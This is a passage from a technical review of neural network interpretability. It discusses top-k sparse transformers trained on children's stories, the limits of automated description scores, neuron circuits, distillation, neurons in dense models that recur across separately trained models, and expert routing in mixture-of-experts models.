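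Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only whether it is monosemantic when it is strongly active, and an activation function that favours strong activations can make those examples more consistent while leaving the weakly activating ones mixed.

### A top-k layer trained on children's stories

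Rescaling cannot reactivate the neurons that the top-k rule sets to zero, although the neurons that stay active can still have weak activations. The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues uses this rule in all five of its neuron layers. It represents each token as a vector of 256 numbers and is trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

The researchers trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven layer widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons, and five settings for k (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). Each model trained on about 4.9 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to neurons that were almost never active.

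They summarised the validation loss, which measures errors in predicting the next token of unseen stories, with the formula

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256 and K is the number that can be active. It explains 94% of the variation in loss. According to the formula, doubling the width reduces the loss by about 2.6%, and doubling the number of active neurons reduces it by about 1%. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

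That figure doesn't include the penalty for going from a dense model, which has no limit on active neurons, to one with 64 active neurons. The main Sparse Transformer needs 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as the dense model with the same loss (1,024).

Very wide and sparse layers also waste neurons. With 16,384 neurons, 22.9% were dead (active on less than one token in a million) at k = 8, and 15.7% at k = 16. The researchers chose 8,192 neurons for their main model because only 3.5% were dead at k = 8.

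They then measured how well short descriptions predict when neurons are active:

1. They picked 100 neurons at random.
2. For each neuron, the language model GPT-4o-mini saw the contexts that activated it most and wrote a description.
3. GPT-4o-mini then received only the description and 20 new contexts. The neuron was active in ten of them, which the researchers sampled in proportion to activation strength, and silent in the other ten.
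4. GPT-4o-mini judged which contexts would activate the neuron. The score is the average proportion of correct answers.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Description score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 0.500 | – |
| Smallest dense model | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense model with equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense model with equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
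| Sparse Transformer, k = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The Sparse Transformer scores 0.366 above chance, compared with 0.105 for the dense model of equal loss and 0.167 for the dense model of equal width, so width explains little of the improvement. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that keeping only the k largest activations of an ordinary model after training also makes its neurons easier to describe, though they remain much harder to describe than the features of sparse autoencoders.

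### What the description score establishes

If the contexts that activate a neuron had nothing in common, a description of some of them would not help GPT-4o-mini recognise others, and the score would be close to 0.5. A score of 0.866 therefore rules out wholly arbitrary firing for most of the neurons. The dense models' low scores also show that neurons do not pass the test automatically.

An average score of 0.866 is still compatible with a good deal of arbitrary firing. If a description never fits the contexts where its neuron is silent and correctly covers a proportion p of those where it is active, its score is (1 + p)/2. An average of 0.866 could therefore mean that the descriptions miss 27% of the active contexts, or that 73 neurons have perfect descriptions and 27 are at chance. The descriptions could also be better than their scores suggest, if GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes when it applies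 them.

A neuron with two unrelated meanings can even get a perfect score, because the score measures whether someone can describe when the neuron fires, and that description can be a short list of unrelated things. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a unit that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. They point out that a test on randomly chosen text would probably contain neither. The Sparse Transformer test avoids this problem because the neuron being tested is active in half of the contexts, but the description "Socrates or Los Angeles" would get all of them right.

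Weak activations have little influence on the score. Suppose a neuron activates at 1 in one kind of context and at 0.1 in another, unrelated kind that is equally common. Sampling in proportion to strength picks the second kind only one time in eleven, so a description that ignores it would still score 0.95. This matters because weak activations are harder to describe in other models. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on a feature's strongest examples fit its weaker activations less well. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), which uses tests that need no descriptions, also found strong activations easier to interpret.

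The score is even weaker evidence of whether a neuron fires every time its component occurs. Suppose two neurons divide the red things between them at random. Both would be described as "red", and both descriptions would score almost perfectly because red things are rare among randomly chosen silent contexts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this "incoherent splitting" in *DECODE* and note that tests of one unit at a time cannot detect it. In a top-k layer, a neuron for red can also miss red things because it falls silent whenever eight others are more active. Testing for these misses would require silent contexts that contain red things.

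The score also gives rare neurons the same weight as common ones. Of the example neurons that Korznikov and colleagues published, one was active on 182 tokens of the sample and another on 11,405. Zhang and Wang found that in sparse autoencoders, the features that contributed most to total activation were systematically less interpretable, so an average over randomly chosen units could be too high. It isn't known whether the same is true of the Sparse Transformer.

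Several studies have found high scores for units that are partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. These scored 0.88 on a similar test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for autoencoders trained on normal transformers and on transformers with randomised weights. These results cast doubt on whether an autoencoder's features belong to the underlying model. The Sparse Transformer's neurons are part of the model, since they carry out its computation, but some of their high score could come from the selectivity that any wide top-k layer has. Scoring a top-k layer with random weights would show how much.

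The design of a test can also let a judge score well without using the description. *SAEBench* (2025) uses ten random contexts and four chosen for their activation, so always answering "silent" would usually be right about 71% of the time. In another common test, the judge sees text with certain tokens marked. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that, for one public set of such items, checking whether the middle token was marked gave an accuracy of 0.979 without any description, while language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. This result relied partly on a reconstruction of the marks. Tests that show whole contexts without marks avoid this shortcut.

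### Components and narrow contexts

A good description can refer to a component that occurs in many combinations or to one particular combination. Korznikov and colleagues examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand, four from each layer, and judged that each responds to one specific concept. The concepts differ a great deal in how general they are:

| Neuron responds to | What varies between contexts | What stays the same |
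|---|---|---|
| throwing | stones, a model, a newspaper | the action |
| loud sounds | a noise or a bang, from fireworks or broken objects | loudness |
| "listen" in phrases like "did not listen" | the characters and the scene | the verb and the negation |
| "from" in phrases like "tired from playing" | playing, working, walking | tiredness and "from" |
| "sure" in phrases like "From that day on, Lily made sure" | the character and the resolution | a stock phrase |

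The throwing neuron looks like compositional reuse, because the same neuron is active whatever the character throws. The "listen" neuron seems to stand for a combination of listening and negation. If the layer has other neurons for "wanted to listen" and "did not eat", then neither listening nor negation has its own unit, and this part of the code is closer to Thorpe's local code. Both neurons are monosemantic and could get a perfect description score.

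The "made sure" neuron apparently responds much more strongly to "made sure" combined with "From that day on" than to "made sure" alone. Its activation reaches 0.071 when "made sure" closely follows the opening phrase, but only 0.007 in a sentence without that phrase, about a girl who "made sure" not to put on too much makeup. This is only one example, and the neuron does generalise across characters and across what they resolve to do. A neuron can therefore be compositional with respect to some components and specific to a combination of others.

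The neurons' weaker activations show a similar mixture. The neuron for the moral of a story peaks at about 0.25 on "lesson" in "learned a hard lesson", and at a tenth of that it responds to "learned that" before a moral. Another neuron is active on the colon or dash before a surprising object, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". At a tenth of its peak activation, it responds to "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away", where no surprising object is about to appear. Such weak activations hardly affect the description score, but they could influence later layers.

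Larger models might have more neurons for specific combinations. In models with softmax linear units, Elhage and colleagues found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They also found that a small model had a neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger one instead had several neurons for individual hexadecimal characters.

The held-out combination test could separate these cases. Researchers could remove all sentences about throwing a particular object from the training data, then check whether the throwing neuron is active on those sentences. For the "listen" neuron, they could compare sentences with only the verb, only the negation, and both. The published results don't include such tests, so it is unclear how many of the 8,192 neurons in each layer stand for reusable components.

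### Small circuits

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits, small groups of neurons that together produce a prediction. Their main example is the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model continues with "eat" with a probability of 98%. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a group that satisfied two measures:

F = P(circuit alone) / P(full model)

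C = P(circuit removed) / P(full model)

They calculate F by setting every neuron outside the circuit to zero, and C by setting the neurons in the circuit to zero. In a perfect circuit, F is 1 and C is 0.

A circuit of 11 neurons had an F of 0.96 and a C of 0.20. Removing 11 random neurons changed the probability by about 0.2%. The circuit's early neurons respond to words such as "something" and to the character's hunger, and its later neurons promote verbs and the word "eat". When the researchers multiplied the hunger neuron's activation by −5, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This suggests the neuron's description fits both the contexts that activate it and its effect on the output.

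They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough for an F of at least 0.95, with a median of 12. The model has about 41,000 neurons, but the top-k rule allows at most 40 to be active per token, so a ten-token prompt activates at most 400. Other researchers have obtained small circuits by making a model's weights sparse instead of its activations.

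Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them left 90% of the original probability, so the model evidently had other neurons that could produce the same word. Each circuit explains only one prompt. The evidence for compositional reuse would be stronger if the hunger neuron played the same role in the circuits for many different sentences about hunger.

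### Can other methods find the neurons?

In the Sparse Transformer, researchers can compare the features that a method finds with the actual neurons. Korznikov and colleagues did this for a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer's output and for a transcoder, which learns to predict that output from the layer's input. Each had 8,192 features with 8 active at a time, the same numbers as for the layer's neurons.

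For each neuron, the researchers found the most similar feature and measured the cosine similarity of their output vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder did worse even though the layer's output is always a sum of at most eight fixed vectors, which is the structure sparse autoencoders are designed to find. A sparse autoencoder's features can therefore reproduce a layer's output well and still differ considerably from the units that produced it.

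### Compressing sparse neurons into dense ones

The Sparse Transformer also allows an experiment on arbitrary reuse with features that a language model learned for itself. Korznikov and colleagues compressed one of its layers into a much smaller dense layer and traced where each sparse neuron went. The procedure, known as distillation, had four steps:

1. They took the middle layer, with 8,192 neurons and k = 8, as the teacher.
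2. They trained a student layer with 1,024 neurons and no top-k rule to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Its normalised error was 0.078, where 0 would be a perfect copy.
3. For each teacher neuron tᵢ, they calculated the average activation of every student neuron sⱼ on the inputs where tᵢ was active, and scaled the averages to add up to 1: a(sⱼ | tᵢ) ∝ E[sⱼ | tᵢ is active].
4. They did the same in reverse, to see which teacher neurons were active when each student neuron was.

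For a typical teacher neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total. For a student neuron, it took about 150 teacher neurons to account for 80%. This difference comes almost entirely from the sizes of the layers. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons uses 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, each student neuron is used by 160 teacher neurons on average. The teacher neurons' dependence on mainly 20 student neurons, rather than hundreds, is more informative. This did not happen in a random baseline.

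One student neuron shows what this sharing looks like. These are the four teacher neurons that contribute most to it:

| Teacher neuron is active on | Words it makes more likely |
|---|---|
| "own" | parts of the body |
| "they" | verbs |
| "together" | "again" and "in" |
| "upon" | expressions of time |

No single property covers these roles, so in meaning the neuron's reuse is arbitrary.

A student neuron's weights are still partly a mixture of the weights of the teacher neurons it serves. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of all the teacher neurons, weighted by their shares from step 4. The cosine similarity between this average and the student neuron's actual weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the neurons. This held for both input and output weights. A similarity of 0.60 means that this particular average accounts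 for 36% of the squared length of the weight vector and leaves most of it unexplained.

The student thus seems to have a spread-feature code. The features and their weights partly predict the student neuron's weights, which would be impossible if the network had assigned codes to whole inputs at random.

Teacher neurons that were often active together tended to be distributed more similarly over the student neurons. The researchers compared pairs of teacher neurons using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average distance was about 0.29 for pairs that were active together far more often than chance, and 0.44 for pairs that were active together less often than chance. Some of the small networks in the previous section similarly merged features that always occurred together.

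The measurement method may explain part of the result. If two teacher neurons are often active on the same inputs, their averages in step 3 partly use the same data and will look similar even if the student represents them separately. Switching on one teacher feature at a time would avoid this. A distance of 0.44 means that even pairs that are rarely active together have 56% of their distributions in common. Some student neurons are probably active for much of what the layer represents.

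It is also unclear whether another student would group the same features together. Training several students from different random weights would show which groupings follow from the data and which are accidents. The student learned only to imitate one layer, whereas ordinary models learn their features and codes together while predicting text.

### Limits of the setting

Children's stories use a small vocabulary and many stock phrases, which may make neurons with clear descriptions easy to find and may lead models to develop neurons for whole phrases. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a five-layer model of this size is unlikely to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. All 35 models started from the same random seed, so the intervals around the description scores reflect which neurons the researchers sampled, not how much the scores would change if the model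 were trained again.

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained larger models, with up to 24 layers, on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They applied the top-k rule with k = 64 to the vectors of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers passed from one layer to the next, and left the last two layers dense. They describe the loss in performance as modest, but some of the losses they report are considerably larger. In the largest model, accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64% to 33%, where guessing would give about 25%.

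Takahashi and colleagues used token entropy to measure how widely each neuron's activity was spread over the vocabulary. It was 6 to 7 in the top-k layers, equivalent to spreading the activity evenly over 400 to 1,100 tokens, and about 9.4 in the early layers of the ordinary models, equivalent to about 12,000 tokens. The top-k neurons were clearly more selective, but token entropy doesn't measure whether the tokens a neuron responds to are related. A neuron that responded equally to 500 randomly chosen tokens would have an entropy of 6.2, the same as one that responded equally to 500 words about work.

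## Observation of neurons in ordinary language models

Ordinary language models have no top-k rule, so most of their neurons are at least slightly active on every token, but researchers can apply the rule after training. At their strongest activations, neurons then look about as meaningful as transcoder features. They look less meaningful across their full range of activations, and few represent anything as narrow as a particular phrase.

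### Reading a dense layer as a top-k layer

Most recent open models use gated neurons like those in the cluster experiments. If the gate is g = w_gate · x and the other weighted sum is u = w_up · x, the activation is σ(g) · u, where σ is a smooth version of ReLU, so it can be positive or negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat the two signs as separate units. When g is large, σ(g) is close to g, and the activation is roughly

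g · u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)².

A strongly positive activation therefore needs a large u + g, and a strongly negative one needs u and g to be far apart. The preferred input direction is w_up + w_gate for positive activations and w_up − w_gate for negative ones, and these directions are roughly at right angles. The inputs that make a neuron strongly positive may be unrelated to those that make it strongly negative, so a researcher who doesn't separate the signs may mistake two simpler units for one polysemantic neuron.

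A layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, has 10,240 neurons and so 20,480 of these units. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest keeping about 50 of them active for each token, so the average unit would be active on about one token in 410.

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) kept only the ten largest activations in a middle layer, which reproduced 16% of the variance of the layer's output in Gemma 2 2B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest activations seem to matter more for the model's predictions than these figures suggest. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct the output of the pruned layers, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than when transcoders replaced the layers, although transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately. The trained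 map partly explains this result, because without it the pruned neurons of Gemma 3 4B did badly on both measures.

Many transcoder features were near copies of single neurons. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 9% of one transcoder's features had input and output directions close to those of one neuron, and these features accounted for 64% of all feature activations. This shows that individual neurons are useful building blocks for describing the layer, but not that each has one meaning. The layer's output is a sum of the neurons' output vectors, so a transcoder can reduce its error by copying a neuron that fires often, whatever that neuron responds to. The copies fire only about a third as often as their neurons, which suggests that each copy covers only some of the inputs that make its neuron fire.

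### The sorting test

To compare neurons with transcoder features, Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test. They gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 ten contexts that activate unit A, ten that activate unit B, and one more context from either unit, which it had to match to the correct unit. In one version, the ten contexts for each unit were those with the strongest activations. In the other, they ranked all the contexts they had stored for a unit by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each.

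Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the judge saw the contexts that activated them most strongly. When the judge saw contexts from the whole activation range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores.

A unit can score high even if it has several meanings. Suppose a neuron has five unrelated meanings, all equally common, and the judge answers correctly whenever the ten examples include the right meaning and guesses otherwise. The examples include it 89% of the time, so the judge would be right on 95% of the neuron's contexts. A neuron with ten meanings would still score 83%. The test therefore detects units whose contexts are too varied for ten examples to cover, but it can miss a unit that is used for a handful of unrelated features.

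Ye and colleagues compared neurons with learned features on the kind of description score that Korznikov and colleagues used for their Sparse Transformer.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Neurons, ten largest activations kept | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons, all activations | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons in a model with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

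Keeping only the largest activations almost closes the gap between neurons and autoencoder features. As with the Sparse Transformer, some of the improvement could come from selecting the largest activations and not from training, since the model with random weights had no threshold.

One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind from Gemma 2 2B, using the ten texts that activated each unit most and without knowing which method the unit came from. The rater found no clear pattern in 32 thresholded neurons, 36 ordinary neurons, 35 autoencoder features and 23 transcoder features. The neurons and autoencoder features were comparable largely because most of both were hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, found a wider gap between neurons and learned features. In a random sample of 50 of each, the neurons were significantly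 less interpretable and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

### Strong and weak activations

These results may mean that a neuron acts as a component when strongly active and as one bit of a code when weakly active. This could happen if a neuron has a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, as many did in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The drop in the sorting test is consistent with this interpretation, as are the more mixed weak activations of the "left" and "right" neuron in their language models.

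Strong activations can be mixed too. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied the 4,096 strongest activations of individual neurons in a million tokens. If the top-k rule kept 84 units per token, the average unit would be active about that often, so the rule would keep most of these activations. They still fell into separate clusters. One neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B had clusters for "red", for "transparent" and "clear", for "display", for "visible" and for "redirect", among others. Several of these concern how things look, and "redirect" begins with "red", but no short description covers them all.

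This neuron was active when the model translated the Russian word for "red", along with two others:

| Neuron | Responds to |
|---|---|
| 5039 | "red", "transparent" and the other clusters above |
| 7405 | colour words and the word "color" |
| 10102 | similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" |

None of the three stands for red alone. A transcoder did learn features that respond only to the word "red", and the output vector of one of them is close to a mixture of neurons:

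0.68 × N5039 + 0.38 × N7405 + two smaller terms.

The cosine similarity between the feature and this mixture is 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. This looks like a spread-feature code, in which neuron 5039 represents "red" if the colour neuron is also active. Another transcoder had a feature that copied neuron 5039 and responded to both "red" and "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski say their evidence is weak that the model itself represents "red" in this way.

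They then tested 50 randomly chosen neurons. For each one, they grouped its strongest activations into 16 clusters according to which other neurons were active. A language model that saw examples from two of a neuron's clusters correctly identified which one a new context came from in 93% of cases. When it saw only the contexts that most activated each cluster's four closest neurons, it was right in 76% of cases. The other active neurons therefore give some information about what a neuron's activation means, as we would expect if the neuron were part of a code. But a judge could also easily tell clusters apart when their meanings are related. For example, the contexts of a neuron for weekdays might divide into Mondays and Fridays.

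The same problem affects attempts to count a neuron's meanings. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language models write a broad description of the contexts that activate a neuron most strongly, break it into separate conditions and group similar conditions together. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. Two groups may be aspects of one property, so these numbers don't show how much of the reuse is arbitrary.

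A unit may also represent different meanings in different ranges of its activation. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that news articles on different subjects produced overlapping bell curves of activation with different averages. In one unit, typical technology articles were in the middle of the technology range, and those near its upper end mixed technology with business. The units were coordinates of the vectors passed between layers, not the neurons discussed here, and the labels were as broad as "business" or "sports". Still, the pattern doesn't fit a simple split in which strong activations are meaningful and weak ones are mixed.

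It is also uncertain whether weak activations are hard to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski say, based on informal checks, that they could be as interpretable as strong ones. A neuron for apologies might respond weakly to expressions of regret, and a judge who saw both kinds of context among ten varied examples could miss the connection. The strong-and-weak reading describes a tendency in the data, and nobody has yet found an activation level at which a neuron changes from one role to the other.

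### Two-word phrases

A phrase like "social security" needs its own representation because its meaning doesn't follow from "social" and "security". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) took 21 such phrases and searched for neurons that respond to each phrase but not to either of its words in other contexts. For each phrase, many individual neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. The paper nevertheless argued that these neurons must be polysemantic, because a language has far more phrases than a layer has neurons.

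Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test to 1,500 phrases. Each phrase had 1,600 examples that contained it, 800 that contained only its first word, and 800 that contained only its second. For each phrase, they chose one neuron in each of the model's first six layers and fitted a probe to its activation. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with the phrase than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also checked whether the phrase appeared in the context that activated the neuron most strongly in ordinary web text.

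| Units | AUC with one unit, by layer | Strongest context contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.85–0.89 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.96–0.99 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.95–0.96 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.98–0.99 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B, neurons in routed experts | 0.87–0.96 | 20.1% |

In their summary, neurons have a mean AUC of 0.988, but in the detailed results, the neurons of Gemma 3 4B come near that figure only when a probe combines eight of them. The 75.6% figure is also specific to one set of transcoders. A second transcoder for Qwen had a similar AUC to the one in the table, but its features matched only 2.6% of the phrases.

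A probe can succeed without a neuron for the phrase because it only has to separate "social security" from similar phrases such as "social media" and "airport security". A neuron for government benefits would do this well, and so would a neuron that is one bit in the codes for "social security" and fifty unrelated phrases, as long as "social media" and "airport security" aren't among them. A probe can also succeed by giving a negative weight to a neuron that is less active on "social security" than on the other phrases. With thousands of neurons to choose from, at least one will probably separate the examples for one of these reasons.

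The phrases are also much rarer in ordinary text than in the test, where they make up half of the examples. The rarest appear about three times in a million tokens. A neuron that exceeded an activation threshold on 90% of these occurrences and 1% of other tokens would look like an excellent detector in a balanced test. But in a million tokens of ordinary text, it would exceed the threshold about 10,000 times, and fewer than three of those would be the phrase.

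The near-zero match rate shows that the chosen neurons aren't dedicated to the phrases, but not that their reuse is arbitrary, since a neuron for government benefits would fail the check too. The probes with eight neurons may have succeeded because phrases have a spread-feature code, or because a set of broader components happen to coincide on the phrase. To tell which, researchers would have to look at what else activates each of the eight neurons.

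Another weakness of probes is that a layer can contain enough information for a probe to succeed without having learned anything about the property. In a different set of classification tasks that Ye and colleagues used, probes on neurons with random weights reached an accuracy of 0.80 in Gemma 2 2B, while probes on the trained model's thresholded neurons reached 0.77. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two scored about the same.

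### Groups of neurons with shared parts

If single neurons are too ambiguous, groups of them might be better units. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for groups by factorizing a table of activations A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token:

A ≈ Z · Y.

Each column of Z is a group that assigns a weight to every neuron, and Y records how strongly each group is present on each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so the method builds each token's activations by adding groups together. It keeps only the largest weights in each group and sets the others to zero. With 100 groups per layer, over three quarters of the groups were more active on sentences that a language model had written to fit their descriptions than on neutral sentences.

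The groups for the days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons found in no other day's group. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised each day's score as the next word by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in all but two cases.

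This is compositional reuse with groups as the units. The core recurs in seven groups because the seven concepts share a component, and the core's effect on the output is about the same in all seven. This is weaker evidence about the individual neurons in the core, any of which could also belong to groups unrelated to days. The weekday groups shared few neurons with other randomly chosen groups, but the researchers extracted at most 400 groups from any layer, and a layer may represent many thousands of features. The method is also biased toward finding shared parts because it can only add groups together.

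### Neurons that recur across models

Observation can also test for arbitrary reuse by comparing separately trained models. If a unit stands for a real component of the data, a second model may well learn a similar unit. If the unit is an arbitrary bit, the second model will probably assign its codes differently. With the sixteen coloured shapes, a compositional code always has a unit that fires for exactly the four red objects. For a given unit in one random code, the chance that another random code has a unit that fires for exactly the same objects is 8 in 1,820, or 0.4%.

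In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five small GPT-2 models trained independently. For each neuron in one model, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in another model over 5 million tokens, then subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other model's layers. The rotation keeps the information in a layer but mixes up its neurons, so a large difference means that the match depends on individual neurons. Late in training, the difference was at least 0.5 for 5.7% of neurons. This share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising to 11.3% at 0.4 and falling to 2.4% at 0.6. Over 80% of the neurons that met the cut-off at one stage of training still met it at the next.

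Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how the number of neurons shared between two language models changes with model size, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons, one from each model, as shared if each was the other's closest match. The number of shared neurons grew with the total number of neurons N as N^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.7. Going from 40,000 neurons to 2 million would therefore multiply the number of shared neurons by about 7 to 15, but reduce their share of the total to 14–31% of what it was. Untrained models had very few matches, and the number of matches didn't rise systematically with size.

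The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew. In the Pythia family of language models, the output vectors of shared neurons increasingly favoured a small set of words, while those of other neurons did not. In image models, the proportion of neurons that a language model classified as responding to a single visual feature rose among shared neurons and fell among the rest.

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which features compete for neurons. The r-th most important feature has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Its isolation s_r measures how far one neuron's activity reflects that feature and not others. The network maximises

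Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s_r),

with a total budget for isolation proportional to N. In the best allocation, the number of features that have a neuron largely to themselves grows as N^(1/β), and the most important of these become steadily more isolated. The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The model assumes that separately trained networks mix the remaining features in different ways, which is the premise of the recurrence test and not something the model can confirm.

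In a case study, the researchers used one shared neuron to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in several programming languages. They selected the functions that activated it most, taking as many as there were JavaScript functions in the collection. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means all the JavaScript and nothing else. An unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of random selection. This is unusually good evidence for compositional reuse, because the shared neuron responded to a common property in about 58,000 different functions and not just in a few top examples. But the evidence concerns only one neuron, which the researchers chose for the purpose.

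A match between models doesn't guarantee that a neuron is compositional. Two models trained on similar text could both merge "red" with "ted" because the words look alike, or both develop a neuron for a stock phrase. The absence of a match is only weak evidence of arbitrary reuse, since one model may split a feature between two neurons while the other represents it with one. A few large activations can also dominate a correlation, so matching neurons may behave alike only when they are strongly active. Calculating the correlations separately for weak activations would test this directly.

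Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder but not the model, so their experiment tests whether a method finds the same features again, not whether a newly trained model would have the same neurons. In their smallest transcoders, 78% of the features that reappeared with a different random seed were copies of neurons, compared with 48% in the largest. With another training method, most of the recurring features were not copies.

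### How the choice of examples affects the result

A neuron's strongest examples also depend on the text that researchers search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron whose top sentences in one dataset seemed to share a clear theme related to song titles. Its top sentences among 58,645 from Wikipedia had nothing to do with that theme. Many other neurons also showed a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern differed between datasets. Each dataset contains only part of a neuron's firing set, and the ten strongest examples are a small and unusually uniform sample of that part. A neuron's theme looks less clear when researchers use text from several sources and include contexts from the whole range of activation.

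Most of these studies also judge a description only by how well it predicts when a neuron is active. A neuron could fire on every red object while later layers use it for something else or don't use it at all. To learn how later layers use a neuron, researchers have to change it and observe the effect on the output, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and other work on neuron circuits do.

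## Observation of expert choice in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models apply the top-k rule by design, with experts as the units. A single expert usually handles many kinds of input that seem to have little in common, though they are probably not a random mixture. The sequence of experts that process a token is much more specific than any single expert, and the neurons inside an expert seem easier to describe than the expert itself.

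### The router as a top-k layer

For each token, the router compares the token's vector x with a weight vector wᵢ for each expert and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

gᵢ(x) = exp(wᵢ · x) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · x).

It keeps the k experts with the largest shares. The layer's output is the sum of gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x) over these experts, where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

The formula for the shares doesn't change the order of the experts, so the selection depends only on the weighted sums wᵢ · x, as in a top-k layer of neurons. The main difference is that an active neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector, whereas an active expert is a small network that can do something different for each input.

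The open model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and activates 4 for each token. OLMoE-1B-7B, another open model, activates 8 of 64. In both, the average expert is active on one token in eight, compared with one in 1,024 for a neuron in the Sparse Transformer. A property as narrow as "throwing" applies to fewer than one token in eight, so each expert has to serve many narrow properties. The router can send tokens with different properties to the same expert because wᵢ can be a sum of several feature directions. If wᵢ points partly towards "spices" and partly towards "diodes", either feature makes expert i more likely to be active.

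### One domain or many unrelated features?

Lasy and colleagues call a narrow category such as anatomy or diseases a "micro-domain", and distinguish two hypotheses about how experts divide up micro-domains. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, which describes compositional reuse, similar micro-domains share an expert, so a broad concept such as "medical text" covers everything the expert handles. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert serves a set of unrelated micro-domains, which is arbitrary reuse.

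They give two reasons to expect the second. One is that it reduces interference. If the same expert handled anatomy and diseases, many tokens would need both kinds of processing at once, and the two could disrupt each other. Spices and diodes rarely come up together, so they can share an expert with little interference. However, similar inputs may also need similar processing, and an expert that handled both could use the same neurons for them.

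The other reason is load balancing. Without a correction, training tends to favour a few experts and neglect the rest, so developers usually add a penalty:

L = N · Σᵢ fᵢ · pᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives and pᵢ is its average share. If the router picks one expert per token, L is 1 when all experts are used equally and N when one expert receives everything. Suppose a program calculates this penalty on a small batch that contains only legal text. The penalty then pushes the router to spread legal text over all the experts, which prevents any of them from specialising in law.

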